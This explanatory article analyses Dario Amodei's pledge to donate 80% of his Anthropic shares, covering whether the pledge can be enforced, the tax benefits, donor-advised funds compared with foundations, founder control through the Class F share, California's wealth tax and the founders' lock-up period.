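In 2022, Anthropic's job advertisements offered a 3-for-1 match on up to half of an employee's equity grant. For people who joined in 2025 or later, the company apparently cut this to a 1-for-1 match on up to a quarter.

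Canelakes cites TechCrunch's estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion of stock, which would bring roughly $53 billion in matching shares at $95 each. That averages about 2.3 matching shares for each one pledged. If every pledge is matched at either 3-for-1 or 1-for-1, roughly $15 billion of the stock gets the higher rate and $8 billion the lower. About two thirds of the pledged stock, by value, would then belong to employees on the older 3-for-1 terms.

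Anthropic's match puts employee pledges in a very different legal position from Amodei's 80% pledge. An employee who signs up promises to give shares, and Anthropic promises to add to the gift. Each promise can be consideration for the other, much like the donors' promises in *University of Southern California v. Bryson*. Anthropic could also be bound by reliance if an employee gave away shares because of the promised match. Amodei's pledge involves no comparable exchange.

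Even so, an employee may not be bound from the day she signs. The plan could let her withdraw until her shares vest, until she leaves the company or until a charity receives them, and a court would normally respect such a term. Press accounts give the match rates but don't make clear when a pledge becomes irrevocable. That date matters for the $23 billion, because stock that employees can still withdraw is legally little more certain than the founders' pledges, although anyone who withdrew would presumably lose the match.

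### Why a donor might avoid a binding pledge

Tax law gives wealthy donors a respectable reason not to make their pledges legally binding. The reason is the rule against self-dealing, which bars private foundations from using their assets to benefit the people who fund or run them. Under the tax code, those people and many of their relatives and companies are "disqualified persons."

The rule covers some payments to legitimate charities. If a donor has a legal duty to pay a university $100 million and his foundation pays it for him, the foundation has paid off his debt, which a Treasury regulation ordinarily treats as self-dealing. If he had no legal duty to pay, the foundation can normally make the same grant. The Council on Foundations' *When to Say “No” to Fulfilling Personal Charitable Pledges* therefore tells foundations that it matters whether a court would enforce the pledge. Foley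 & Lardner's *Private Foundation Grants Used to Satisfy Personal Pledges May be Self-Dealing* says the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) takes the same position.

The donor owes a penalty tax of 10% of the amount for each year until he corrects the breach, or $10 million a year in this example. If he still doesn't correct it, he can owe another 200%, or $200 million. To correct it, he would generally have to repay the foundation.

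So if Amodei expects to give through a private foundation, he has a reason to avoid binding personal pledges to other charities. But he could fairly easily avoid the problem by having the foundation make the pledge itself, so that he never owed the debt. He could also make a binding promise to fund his own foundation, because the regulations don't treat a donor's charitable promise to a foundation as a forbidden loan until the payment is due. The self-dealing rules therefore don't explain why the whole 80% has to be revocable.

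They explain even less if he uses donor-advised funds. Section 4967 of the tax code separately penalizes grants from these funds that give the donor more than an incidental benefit. Lawyers used to worry that using a fund to pay a donor's pledge counted as such a benefit. The IRS's *Notice 2017-73* (2017) described proposed rules that would allow these payments. Ropes & Gray's *IRS Notice Provides Guidance on use of Donor Advised Funds for Pledges* (2017) explains that the rules would cover even a legally binding pledge.

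The notice sets three conditions. The fund's sponsor, the charity that runs it, must not mention the pledge when it makes the grant. The donor must not get any other benefit that is more than incidental, and he must not claim a tax deduction for the grant. He could already claim one for his original gift to the fund.

The IRS reasoned that a sponsor often can't tell whether a donor's promise to another charity is legally binding, since that depends on state law and on dealings the sponsor didn't see. The notice is weaker than a final regulation, but donors can rely on its approach until the government issues further guidance. Amodei could therefore sign a binding pledge to a charity and, if he met the three conditions, recommend that a donor-advised fund pay it. The IRS's *Taxes on Taxable Distributions From Donor Advised Funds Under Section 4966* (2023) proposed detailed rules for these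 funds under a neighbouring section of the tax code.

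## How do donor-advised funds work, and what does the filing show of Amodei's?

A donor-advised fund lets a donor give shares away now and choose later which charities receive the money. The gift is final once the shares change hands, so Amodei could not take back anything he put into such a fund, but he could spend decades deciding which causes get the money. The filing connects him to two of these funds because he can vote shares that other people gave to them. It is not established that he has put any of his own shares into one.

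American community foundations have run donor-advised funds since the 1930s, and the funds became common after the investment firm Fidelity set up a charity to offer them in 1991. The tax code defines a donor-advised fund as an account that is identified with a particular donor's contributions, that a public charity (the sponsor) owns and controls, and whose investments or distributions the donor can expect to advise on. Sponsors include the charitable arms of big financial firms, local foundations and newer online services such as Daffy. Anthropic works with Daffy on employees' giving, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

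### Following one block of shares

Suppose Amodei gives 1 million shares, worth $83 million at the offer price, to a sponsor in California. The sponsor doesn't have to accept them, and will want to know whether a lock-up applies, who can vote the shares and how soon it can sell. If it accepts, the firm that keeps Anthropic's register of shareholders replaces Amodei's name with the sponsor's, and the gift is complete. Until then he can change his mind for any reason. Afterwards he can't recover the shares, even if he loses the rest of his fortune or falls out with the sponsor.

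Legally, Amodei's account is an entry in the sponsor's books, even if it has his name on it. When the National Heritage Foundation, a sponsor in Virginia, filed for bankruptcy in 2009, its creditors had a claim on the money in donors' accounts because that money belonged to the foundation.

The sponsor next decides whether to sell the shares or hold them. Most sponsors sell donated stock as soon as they can and let the donor choose from a menu of investments for the proceeds. The donor can ask for a slower sale but needs a clear agreement to rely on one. In December 2017 Emily and Malcolm Fairbairn, who ran a hedge fund in California, gave Fidelity Charitable 1.93 million shares of a small listed company, Energy Recovery. Fidelity Charitable sold all of them within hours, on the last trading day of the year, and the price fell sharply. The Fairbairns sued, claiming that Fidelity Charitable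 had promised to sell gradually. A federal judge ruled against them in 2021 because they had not proved that it made the promise.

Selling 1 million Anthropic shares would hardly affect the price, but a sponsor with all 192.5 million of the shares Amodei has pledged would need to sell more carefully. Federal law also limits how much of one company a private foundation or donor-advised fund can hold, counting the votes of the donor and people connected to him. The limit generally doesn't apply to holdings of up to 2%. Amodei's pledged shares are about 1.1% of Anthropic, so a fund of his could probably keep them indefinitely. If all seven founders gave their 80% to a single fund, it would hold about 8% of a company that its donors controlled, and it would normally have five years to sell most of that stake.

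Suppose the sponsor sells the million shares at $80 each, leaving $80 million in Amodei's account. He can then recommend a grant, such as $5 million to a vaccine research institute. The sponsor checks that the institute is an eligible charity and that the grant gives Amodei no improper benefit. It can legally refuse, but in practice sponsors follow nearly all lawful recommendations, because donors who expected refusals would give elsewhere next time. If it approves the grant, the sponsor pays the institute from its own funds and keeps the other $75 million invested until Amodei recommends another grant.

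So the choice of cause stays open long after the gift is complete. Amodei could favour vaccines this year and job retraining in ten years. He could also name relatives or colleagues to advise on the account after his death, and people who never made the pledge would then decide where some of the money went.

Amodei could not use his account to send money directly to workers who had lost their jobs to AI, because a sponsor owes a penalty tax if it makes a grant from a donor-advised fund to an individual. He could recommend a grant to a charity that makes such payments, as long as the charity chose the recipients. He also could not use the account to support a political candidate or to pay himself or his family.

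Anthropic has its own donor-advised fund, which is already making grants. In November the company promised the San Francisco Foundation $50 million for the fund, which will support Bay Area charities until the end of 2027. Canelakes reports that the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter, the charity GLIDE and a firefighters' toy programme. That is 1% of the pledge, a reasonable start for a fund announced the same month, but it shows that charities may have received much less than the headline figure.

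### How a foundation or an LLC would differ

Amodei could also give through a private foundation or a philanthropic LLC, the form Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan chose in 2015 for the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative.

| | Donor-advised fund | Private foundation | Philanthropic LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the final say on grants? | The sponsor, which usually follows the donor's advice | The foundation's board, which the donor can chair | The donor, if he owns the company |
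| Can the donor take the assets back? | No | No | Yes |
| Minimum yearly payout | None for an individual account | About 5% of investment assets | None |
| What can the public see? | The sponsor's grants, but not which account paid for each | Each grant, in a yearly tax return | Whatever the donor publishes |
| How long does it take to set up? | Days | Often months, including approval by the IRS | Days |

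A foundation gives the donor more control than a donor-advised fund, since he can appoint its board and hire its staff. It can also run its own research programmes and, with IRS approval of its procedures, give scholarships to individuals. But it has to file detailed public accounts and obey the self-dealing rules. The low running costs that attract smaller donors to donor-advised funds would matter much less to Amodei, since a donor with $16 billion could easily afford the staff.

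An LLC leaves him the most freedom because it can make grants, invest in companies and pay for political advocacy from the same pool. Anthropic gave $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, which Canelakes classifies as policy spending, not charity. Amodei could make a similar payment through an LLC, but a sponsor would normally refuse to make it from a donor-advised fund.

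That freedom also makes the commitment less final, because Amodei could still sell shares held in his own LLC and spend the money on himself. He could not revoke a transfer to a donor-advised fund or a foundation, so either would give outsiders much better evidence that he was keeping his word. Both also bring a tax deduction earlier than an LLC does.

Both LLCs and private foundations can give to a donor-advised fund. A foundation can generally count the gift towards its yearly 5% minimum, so it can meet that requirement before any working charity has received anything.

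How quickly money reaches charities usually depends more on the donor than on the legal form. A donor-advised fund can pay a charity within days of a recommendation, and it suits someone who wants to give a large block of stock before hiring advisers or choosing causes. Critics object to these funds because they also make it very easy for donors to delay payments to charities.

### Does the money sit?

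A private foundation has to distribute roughly 5% of its investment assets each year. If Amodei put $16 billion into one, it would have to pay out about $800 million a year, though its own running costs could count toward that. No federal rule would require a donor-advised fund account holding the same sum to pay out anything.

Critics object that the donor receives a tax deduction when he makes the gift, while the charities that justify the deduction may wait decades for the money. Ray Madoff, a law professor at Boston College, has made this argument for years. She also points out that investment firms earn fees on the money while it stays in the accounts. In 2021 Senators Angus King and Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to address the delay. The bill, which Congress did not pass, would have allowed an immediate deduction only for gifts to be distributed within about 15 years. Donors who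 wanted up to 50 years would have received their income tax deduction only when the money went out.

Sponsors reply that donors give the money away much faster than the law requires of foundations. The DAF Research Collaborative, a group of academics who study these funds, found that accounts across the United States granted about $65 billion in 2024 and had held about $256 billion at the end of 2023. That is a payout rate of about 25%, five times the foundation minimum.

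The arithmetic is right, but the comparison overstates how much the funds pay out relative to foundations. Donors added about $90 billion to their accounts during 2024, and some of the year's grants came from that new money. Counting contributions as part of the amount available, the rate is $65 billion divided by $346 billion, or about 19%. Some grants also went from one sponsor to another, so they counted as payouts without reaching a working charity. The 5% for foundations is a legal minimum, and many pay more, so the funds' rate should be compared with what foundations actually distribute.

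None of these corrections brings the rate close to 5%, and most of the money in donor-advised funds as a whole does not sit idle.

The national payout rate is a poor guide to any one account, though. If a sponsor has 100 accounts of $1 million each, and 25 donors give away everything while 75 give nothing, the sponsor's payout rate is 25%. Real accounts are less extreme but still vary widely. The DAF Research Collaborative's *National Study on Donor Advised Funds* (2024) covers more than 50,000 accounts. The median account paid out 9% in 2022, half the mean of 18%, and about 22% of accounts made no grants from 2020 through 2022.

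Even a very large idle account could have little effect on the average payout rate. If a $16 billion fund had made no grants in 2024, including it in the national figures would have lowered the rate from about 25% to about 24%. The sector's average is therefore almost useless for predicting what Amodei would do with his own fund.

Many sponsors have their own rules for inactive accounts. Typically, a sponsor contacts a donor who has recommended no grants for several years, and if the donor still does nothing, the sponsor chooses grants for the account. This gets money out of forgotten accounts, but a donor who is deliberately waiting can usually satisfy the rule by recommending an occasional small grant.

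Donors can have good reasons to wait. A donor might be saving for a research institute that costs more than one year's gifts, or might not know enough yet to spend billions well. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy matches funders with scientific projects, said in ABC News's coverage of Anthropic's listing that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard." The case for waiting is probably strongest in the first few years of a gift as big as Amodei's, since few charities could absorb $16 billion quickly. It weakens over time, and it would be especially weak for someone who, like Amodei, expects AI to disrupt the economy soon.

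Requiring each account to pay out 5% a year would be a modest reform, because an account that earned 7% would still grow. The rule would guarantee charities some income from every account, but it would not make donors spend all the money in their lifetimes.

### The shares that Amodei votes

The filing's ownership table lists about 4.6 million shares, worth $382 million at the offer price, in donor-advised funds beside Amodei's name. These shares are probably not a first instalment of his pledge.

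Under the SEC's rules, a table of this kind covers "beneficial ownership", which includes the power to vote shares as well as the power to sell them, so it can list a person beside shares he never owned and cannot profit from. Dina reports from the filing that Amodei can vote shares that others give to two charity funds. Rijo writes that the exhibits include two irrevocable proxies over charities' shares, which fits Dina's description well.

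All three accounts most likely concern the same stock. If so, other people gave the 4.6 million shares, and Amodei's name appears beside them only because he votes them. The shares would then not count towards his 80% or be evidence that he has completed any gift of his own. He may still have given some of them himself.

The donors were probably Anthropic employees, since the company has long encouraged them to donate stock and works with sponsors of donor-advised funds. But 4.6 million shares is a small part of what employees have pledged. TechCrunch estimates their pledges at $23 billion, which at $95 a share is about 242 million shares, more than 50 times as many.

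A proxy is the authority to vote someone else's shares. The owner can normally cancel a proxy at any time, but can't cancel an irrevocable one while it lasts. Delaware law enforces an irrevocable proxy only if its holder has a recognised interest in the shares or in the company. The charity still owns the shares and receives any dividends and the money from a sale. Amodei's right to vote the stock would not by itself let him take it back or decide which charities benefit.

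Start-ups often want arrangements like this before they list, because a gift of stock can otherwise give votes to an outside organisation that management doesn't know. That may be why these proxies exist, but the reason is not public. They give Amodei very little extra power at present, because Anthropic has billions of voting shares and the 4.6 million covered by the proxies carry well under a tenth of 1% of the general vote. The proxies would matter more if they also covered future gifts and employees sent most of their pledged stock to the same two funds.

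Amodei also could not easily use the proxies to keep the votes on his own pledged shares. The IRS has ruled that a donor who gives stock to charity but keeps the right to vote it has given only part of his interest, and so can lose the tax deduction. This is another reason to think the 4.6 million shares came from other people.

There is also no good evidence about which vehicle Amodei prefers. He did not explain in his January essay how he would hold the money before it reached charities. The filing's list of vehicles, as Sataua describes it, covers all seven founders. Donors often choose donor-advised funds for flexibility and tax reasons, but attributing those reasons to Amodei would be a guess.

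Amodei's interest in choosing causes carefully seems to go back a long way. Jared Kaplan has recalled that when he and Amodei were doctoral students, they shared a car to a fellowship event and spent the ride discussing how to find out which kinds of charity do the most good, ABC News reports. That interest might incline a donor towards a donor-advised fund, which lets him choose charities later, but it would fit a foundation with a research staff just as well.

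On 20 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on television that one or more of Anthropic's co-founders would donate within weeks to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children. The ABC News report of his remarks does not identify Amodei as a donor.

### What giving would cost him in power

At many technology companies, a founder who gives away most of his shares also gives away control. Zuckerberg controlled Facebook through shares with ten votes each, which generally lost their extra votes when he transferred them. In 2016 the company proposed a new class of non-voting stock so that he could give away most of his fortune and stay in charge. Shareholders sued, and Facebook dropped the plan the next year.

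Anthropic's founders do not face that problem, because their control comes from the Founder LLC's Class F share, not from how much ordinary stock they own. That share carries a fixed 50.1% of the general vote, which does not shrink when the founders donate their own shares. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that new stock can't dilute it either. Anthropic kept these terms in the amendment it filed the day before setting the final price.

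To remain in the LLC, Amodei has to keep 2% of his Class A shares, the ordinary voting stock that the public can buy. He had about 238 million of these shares before the offering, not counting his options and stock units, so he would need to keep about 4.8 million, worth roughly $395 million at $83 each. If he gives away exactly 80% and sells nothing more, he will have about ten times the minimum. He could then sell almost nine tenths of those shares and still be a member.

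Amodei would lose the votes attached to the shares he gave away, but they are a small part of the total. He owns about 1.4% of Anthropic, and all the Class A shares together have 49.9% of the general vote. Each Class A share counts for slightly more than these figures suggest, because Amazon and Google together hold about 28% of the company in non-voting Class N stock (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). So Amodei's own shares carry roughly 1% of the general vote, and giving away 80% of them would reduce that by about 0.8 percentage points.

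So he could give away four fifths of his stake and keep almost all of his formal power. That removes one of the most common reasons founders delay giving, which is that they need their shares to protect their position.

Amodei has to share the Class F vote with the other founders. If a majority of them can't agree on how to use it, Lichtenberg writes, it splits in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if the founders were deadlocked over a proposal that Class A holders favoured by 60% to 40%, the Class F share's 50.1% would split the same way, and the proposal would pass with 60% of the combined vote. Amodei therefore can't direct the Class F vote unless enough of the other founders agree with him, however many ordinary shares he has kept.

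The share's power is also limited. In ordinary elections, the general vote elects only three of the seven directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, elects the other four. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, nevertheless expects the founders to "largely run Anthropic indefinitely" through the Class F share, because they can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. His view of who would win a serious conflict is plausible, but it depends on the support of the employees, who have their own class of stock with votes on certain limited matters.

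The Class F share disappears if fewer than three founders remain in the LLC for 90 days. The pledge alone can't cause that, because a founder who gives away 80% of his shares keeps 20%, well above the 2% threshold. Founders could cause it by giving away all their shares, but each would lose his say in the controlling vote by donating the last 2%.

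## What are the tax benefits of giving Anthropic shares to a donor-advised fund?

If Amodei gave Anthropic shares to a donor-advised fund, he would owe no capital gains tax on them, could deduct their value from his taxable income up to a yearly limit, and would remove them from his taxable estate. The deduction for a gift of a million shares could save him tens of millions of dollars. If he gave 80% of his stake, he could use only a small fraction of the deduction, and avoiding capital gains tax would matter far more.

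The pledge itself brings Amodei none of these benefits. Section 170 of the tax code, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Charitable, etc., contributions and gifts*, allows a deduction only for a contribution "payment of which is made within the taxable year". Under the IRS's *Publication 526 (2025), Charitable Contributions*, even a donor who gives a charity a signed promissory note, a much firmer promise than Amodei's, can deduct nothing until he pays it. A donor also can't deduct a gift that a later event could undo, unless the chance of that is negligible. Amodei would therefore lose no tax benefit by withdrawing his pledge.

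### Capital gains tax

A person who sells shares owes tax on the gain, which is the sale price minus the cost basis (the amount the seller is treated as having paid). Founders usually pay a tiny fraction of a cent per share, so nearly the whole sale price is gain. The top federal rate on shares held for more than a year is 20%, plus a 3.8% tax on investment income. California taxes gains like other income, at up to 13.3%, which brings the top combined federal and state rate to 37.1%. The state rate may change, because California voters approved a tax on high incomes in November 2026, according to LAist's *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (2026).

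A donor who gives shares away hasn't sold them, so he has no gain to report. The fund's sponsor is a tax-exempt charity, so it normally owes no tax on the gain either when it sells the shares.

To avoid tax on the gain, the donor has to complete the gift before a sale is practically certain. In *Hoensheid v. Commissioner* (2023), a business owner gave shares to Fidelity Charitable two days before the sale of his company closed. The US Tax Court ruled that he owed tax on the gain, and it denied his deduction because his appraisal didn't meet the rules. By the same reasoning, Amodei couldn't have avoided tax on the 3.38 million shares he sold in the offering by donating them just before the sale.

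Donating the shares saves capital gains tax only if Amodei would otherwise have sold them. If he had kept them for life, he would have owed none. His heirs wouldn't owe it on his gain either, because the tax code resets the cost basis of inherited shares to their value at the owner's death. Supporters of a California wealth tax objected to this in their proposal, which GrowSF's *The 2026 Billionaire Tax Act* reprints.

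### The income tax deduction

A donor who has held shares for more than a year can generally deduct their full market value, even though he never paid tax on the gain. If he has held them for a year or less, he can usually deduct only his cost basis. Amodei has held his founder shares for well over a year, but he might not have held shares from recent stock awards that long.

A donor who gives appreciated shares to a public charity, including the sponsor of a donor-advised fund, can deduct up to 30% of adjusted gross income (income before most deductions) each year. The donor can carry any excess forward for five years, after which it expires.

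Congress added two restrictions that took effect in 2026. One is a floor that lets a donor deduct only the part of his gifts above 0.5% of his income. The Tax Adviser's *Planning for new charitable contribution limits* explains that a donor whose gifts stay within the yearly limit permanently loses the deduction for the amount below the floor. A donor who exceeds the limit can add that amount to what he carries forward, but the floor applies again the next year.

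The other restriction caps the federal tax that people in the top bracket save at 35 cents for each dollar they give, down from 37 cents, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New Limitations on Charitable Deductions Take Effect in 2026* (2025). The law does this by removing 2/37 of their itemized deductions.

The deduction is probably worth much less than 35 cents on the dollar to Amodei. That figure assumes the deduction offsets salary or other income taxed at 37%, but most of his 2026 income probably came from the $280 million share sale, and the federal income tax rate on long-term gains is only 20%. After the 2/37 reduction, each dollar he deducts against those gains saves him about 19 cents. The deduction doesn't reduce the 3.8% investment tax.

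California has its own charitable deduction, without the new federal floor and cap. But the state reduces high earners' itemized deductions by about 6% of their income, to a maximum of 80% of the affected deductions.

### Estate tax

The federal estate tax is 40% of what a person leaves above an exemption, which is $15 million in 2026. California has no estate tax. Shares that Amodei gives to charity during his life leave his estate, along with any later growth in their value. If he instead left shares worth $87.64 million to his family, and other assets had already used up the exemption, the tax would be about $35 million.

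He could get the same estate tax saving by leaving the shares to charity in his will, because charitable bequests are deductible without limit. Estate tax is therefore a reason to give to charity instead of family, but not to give soon.

The estate tax saving also overlaps with the capital gains saving, so adding 40% to 37.1% would exaggerate the benefit. If Amodei sold a share and left the cash to his family, capital gains tax would take 37.1% and estate tax 40% of the rest, for a total of about 62%. If he left them the share itself, only the 40% estate tax would apply.

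### A gift of one million shares

Suppose a donor living in California gives one million Anthropic shares to a donor-advised fund at $87.64, the closing price on 23 November 2026. The gift is worth $87.64 million. (The IRS would actually value it at the average of the day's high and low prices.) The example also assumes that:

- his cost basis is zero, he has held the shares for more than a year, and he can sell them freely;
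- he has $300 million of other income this year, all of it long-term gain from selling other shares;
- he makes no other gifts and pays the top rates of 20%, 3.8% and 13.3%;
- small items don't matter, such as the lower tax brackets, the limited federal deduction for state taxes, and an exclusion that can shelter about $10 million of gain on stock in a small company.

His $300 million income is meant to roughly match Amodei's in 2026, when Amodei sold $280 million of stock. The table compares giving the shares directly with selling them, paying the tax and giving the rest.

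| | Gives the shares | Sells them and gives the cash |
|---|---|---|
| Federal tax on the gain | $0 | $20.9 million |
| California tax on the gain | $0 | $11.7 million |
| Amount that reaches the fund | $87.6 million | $55.1 million |
| Federal tax saved by the deduction | $16.3 million | $10.1 million |
| California tax saved by the deduction | $9.3 million | $4.2 million |

If he gives the shares, the yearly limit is 30% of $300 million, or $90 million, which covers the whole gift. The 0.5% floor removes $1.5 million and the cap another $4.7 million, leaving a federal deduction of $81.5 million. At a 20% rate, that saves him $16.3 million in federal tax. California reduces his deduction by about $18 million, and the remaining $69.7 million saves him $9.3 million in state tax at 13.3%.

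If he sells first, the sale raises his income to about $388 million, and he pays $32.5 million of the proceeds in tax, so his gift is smaller. Cash gifts have a higher federal limit of 60% of income, but that doesn't help him because he was already under the lower limit. His higher income also increases the floor and California's reduction.

Giving the shares directly therefore puts 59% more into the fund than selling them first and saves the donor about $11 million more in tax, so there is almost no tax reason to sell first.

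The donor would still be richer if he sold the shares and kept the $55.1 million left after tax. By giving them away, he loses that money but saves $25.6 million in tax on his other income, so the gift costs him about $29.6 million, or 34 cents for each dollar that reaches the fund. The federal and state governments collect $58 million less than if he had sold the shares.

The tax saving depends heavily on the kind of income he has. If the $300 million had been salary, the same deduction would have saved him about $30 million in federal tax instead of $16.3 million.

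### A gift of billions

The deduction is much less useful for the whole pledge. Amodei's 192.5 million pledged shares are worth $16.9 billion at $87.64 a share. If he gave them all at once, he could claim deductions in the year of the gift and the next five years, but after the 0.5% floor he could deduct at most 29.5% of his income each year.

| Income in each of the six years | Total he could deduct | Part of the $16.9 billion gift |
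|---|---|---|
| $18 million | $32 million | 0.2% |
| $300 million | $531 million | 3.1% |
| $1 billion | $1.8 billion | 10.5% |
| $9.6 billion | $16.9 billion | All of it |

The $18 million row is close to his total pay for 2025, but his salary was only $654,167, Dina reports, so his taxable income may have been quite different. To use the whole deduction, he would need $9.6 billion of income a year for six years. That comes to $57.6 billion, far more than the value of his entire stake, which is about $21 billion.

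Spreading the gifts over more years would help only a little. With $300 million of income a year, he could give $90 million of stock a year without exceeding the limit, but at that rate he would need about 187 years to give away $16.9 billion.

Selling shares would raise Amodei's income and let him deduct more, but he plans to keep only 20% of his stake. If he gave away 80% and sold the other 20% at the same price, the proceeds would equal a quarter of the gift. He could deduct up to 30% of that income, or about 7.5% of the gift. This percentage doesn't depend on the share price at the time of the gift, but it would be higher if he sold his own shares later at a higher price or had a lot of other income.

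Selling shares only to use up the deduction wouldn't make sense either. Each extra $100 million of sales would cost Amodei $37.1 million in tax and let him deduct about $30 million more of his gift, which would save him roughly $9 million. But if he wants to sell some shares anyway, a large unused deduction would reduce the tax on those sales by about a quarter.

He could use far more of the deduction by selling all 192.5 million shares and giving the cash, because the sale would create $16.9 billion of income and the higher deduction limit for cash gifts would apply. But he would still lose about 20% of the proceeds to tax, so roughly $13.5 billion would reach the fund, compared with $16.9 billion if he gave the shares.

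For a gift this large, avoiding capital gains tax is the most valuable benefit if Amodei would otherwise sell the pledged shares. Tax on the sale would be about $6.3 billion. If he had $300 million of income a year, the deduction would save him about $158 million over six years, one fortieth as much. If he would otherwise keep the shares and leave them to his family, the main benefit would be avoiding about $6.7 billion in estate tax.

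On these figures, Amodei could use so little of the deduction that the familiar complaint about donors getting it early would concern only a minor public cost. The larger cost would be the tax on the gain, which the government would lose however quickly the fund paid the money out.

The deduction limits also give him a mild reason to spread his gifts over the years when he sells stock, but the savings are too small to explain a decision about $16.9 billion.

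### How a private foundation differs

Amodei would also avoid capital gains tax and estate tax by giving the shares to a private foundation, but the deduction would be less generous than for a donor-advised fund, especially for shares that don't trade on an exchange.

| | Donor-advised fund | Private foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly limit for appreciated shares | 30% of income | 20% of income |
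| Limit on an income of $300 million | $90 million | $60 million |
| Deduction for listed shares | Market value | Market value |
| Deduction for unlisted shares | Appraised market value | Cost basis |
| Tax when the recipient sells | Normally none | 1.39% of the gain |

Before Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, this difference was very large. If Amodei had given a million shares to an ordinary private foundation in October, he could have deducted only what he paid for them, probably close to nothing. He could have deducted their appraised value, perhaps tens of millions of dollars, by giving them to a donor-advised fund instead, which is one reason founders and employees of private companies often choose these funds.

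Anthropic's listing removed most of the tax advantage that a donor-advised fund had over a foundation. The IRS lets donors deduct the full value of shares given to a foundation if market quotations are readily available on the day of the gift. Shares that Amodei can't yet sell freely might not qualify, because the quoted price is for shares without that restriction. The restriction could also lower the value he could deduct for a gift to a donor-advised fund.

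The full deduction for gifts to foundations also stops once a donor and his family have given more than 10% of a company's stock. Dario and Daniela Amodei together own less than 3% of Anthropic, so they won't reach that limit.

A private foundation also pays a 1.39% tax on its investment income, and it takes over the donor's low cost basis. If it sold all 192.5 million shares at $87.64, it would owe about $235 million. A donor-advised fund would not owe this tax. For Amodei, the tax is probably a bigger financial difference between the two than the deduction limits, but it is only 1.4% of the gift, so he could reasonably accept it for the greater control a foundation would give him.

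### Limits on business holdings

Congress limited how much of one company a foundation or donor-advised fund can hold, to stop donors from using charities to keep control of their businesses. GovInfo's *Title 26—Internal Revenue Code § 4943* sets the basic limit at 20% of the voting stock, minus the percentage that the donor and people connected to him own. The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the general vote, which might seem to leave a founder's fund no room under that limit.

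That isn't a problem for Amodei acting alone, because the shares he has pledged fall within the 2% exemption. According to the IRS, the exemption applies if the charity and its related foundations together own no more than 2% of the voting stock and no more than 2% of the total value. It applies regardless of how many votes the donor has.

The special share could matter if the founders pooled their gifts, since even the Amodei siblings' pledged shares together would slightly exceed 2% of the company. Treasury regulations generally measure voting stock by its power to elect directors. The general vote elects three of Anthropic's seven directors, so the special share has about 21% of the power to elect the board. A fund advised by all seven founders would be over the 20% limit before counting any of its own shares. A fund advised only by the two siblings would probably stay under it, because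 the rules would normally count only their part of the special share.

Even if all seven founders used one fund, they might be able to argue for the higher 35% limit, which applies when unconnected people control the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four directors, but the IRS might not accept this as outside control, given how much influence the founders have.

If a fund over the limit couldn't sell the excess within the usual five years, the IRS could allow it another five. After that, the penalty starts at 10% of the excess holding and can rise to 200%, according to the IRS's *Taxes on excess business holdings*. The founders can easily avoid this by using separate funds, as long as each advises only his or her own.

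### California's billionaire tax

In November 2026, California voted on Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5% on the net worth of billionaires who lived in the state on 1 January. Voters rejected it by 52.8% to 47.2% (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*), so it doesn't affect anything Amodei gives now. If it had passed, he would have owed about $1 billion on his remaining Anthropic stock, assuming he was a California resident and the share price was still $87.64 on 31 December, the valuation date.

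Under the text of Proposition 40 published by the California Secretary of State, a charitable pledge would have reduced a person's net worth only if the charity could legally enforce it and the donor had made it by 15 October 2025. Amodei's pledge was probably early enough, but no charity could enforce it, so he would have owed the tax on all the shares he had promised to give away. A binding pledge of the same 80%, made before the deadline, would have saved him about $830 million.

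Lawyers disagreed about whether completed gifts would reduce a person's net worth under California's proposed billionaire tax. The text counted property worth more than $1 million towards a person's net worth if they had transferred it for less than market value after 15 October 2025. Lurie, Copans and colleagues (2026) warned in *California’s Billionaire Tax is Headed to the November Ballot* that this might include charitable donations. Foley & Lardner argued that completed gifts could reduce net worth. The first reading was probably better, because the clause made no exception for gifts to charity. On that reading, Amodei would have owed the same tax whether he gave his shares to a donor-advised fund in 2026 or kept them.

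The union behind Proposition 40 plans to try again in 2028, Hwang reports. According to *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026), the union will face a new obstacle in Proposition 42, a measure against wealth taxes that passed at the same election. If a later tax passed with a similar cut-off date, Amodei could lower his bill by completing gifts before that date, but not by repeating a pledge he can revoke.

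## When can he give the shares, and how would outsiders know?

Amodei can't freely sell most of his Anthropic shares until late 2027, and he may not be able to give them away before then either. When he gives shares, the public should learn of it within two business days, because he is a director and the chief executive of a listed company. But public records usually show only the first recipient of a gift. If that is a donor-advised fund, outsiders can't tell from those records when the money reaches working charities.

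### The founders' lock-up

A lock-up is a period after a share listing in which insiders may not freely sell or transfer their shares. The banks running an offering usually require one to stop insiders from flooding the market while the stock is new. Anthropic's founders have the company's longest lock-up. Canelakes reports that it lasts up to 365 days from the prospectus of 18 November 2026, but could end sooner, after Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2027. Some of their shares, 29% according to Novaknown, can be sold or transferred from around day 180.

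| Date | Founders' shares | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2026 | Lock-up begins | Each founder's holding, in the prospectus |
| 23 November 2026 | Still locked | Reports of the Amodeis' sales in the offering |
| By the end of April 2027 | Still locked | A new ownership table for directors and top executives |
| About 17 May 2027 | 29% come free | Any gift or sale of shares by Amodei, within two business days |
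| Late October to mid-November 2027 | Lock-up may end after third-quarter results | The same |
| 18 November 2027 | Lock-up ends at the latest | The same |
| May to November 2028 | Free | Tax returns for 2027 from a foundation or a fund's sponsor |

An early end to the lock-up would probably save the founders only a few days or weeks. The third quarter ends on 30 September, and Anthropic should then have about 45 days, until mid-November, to file its report. If it published results in late October, the lock-up might end about three weeks early.

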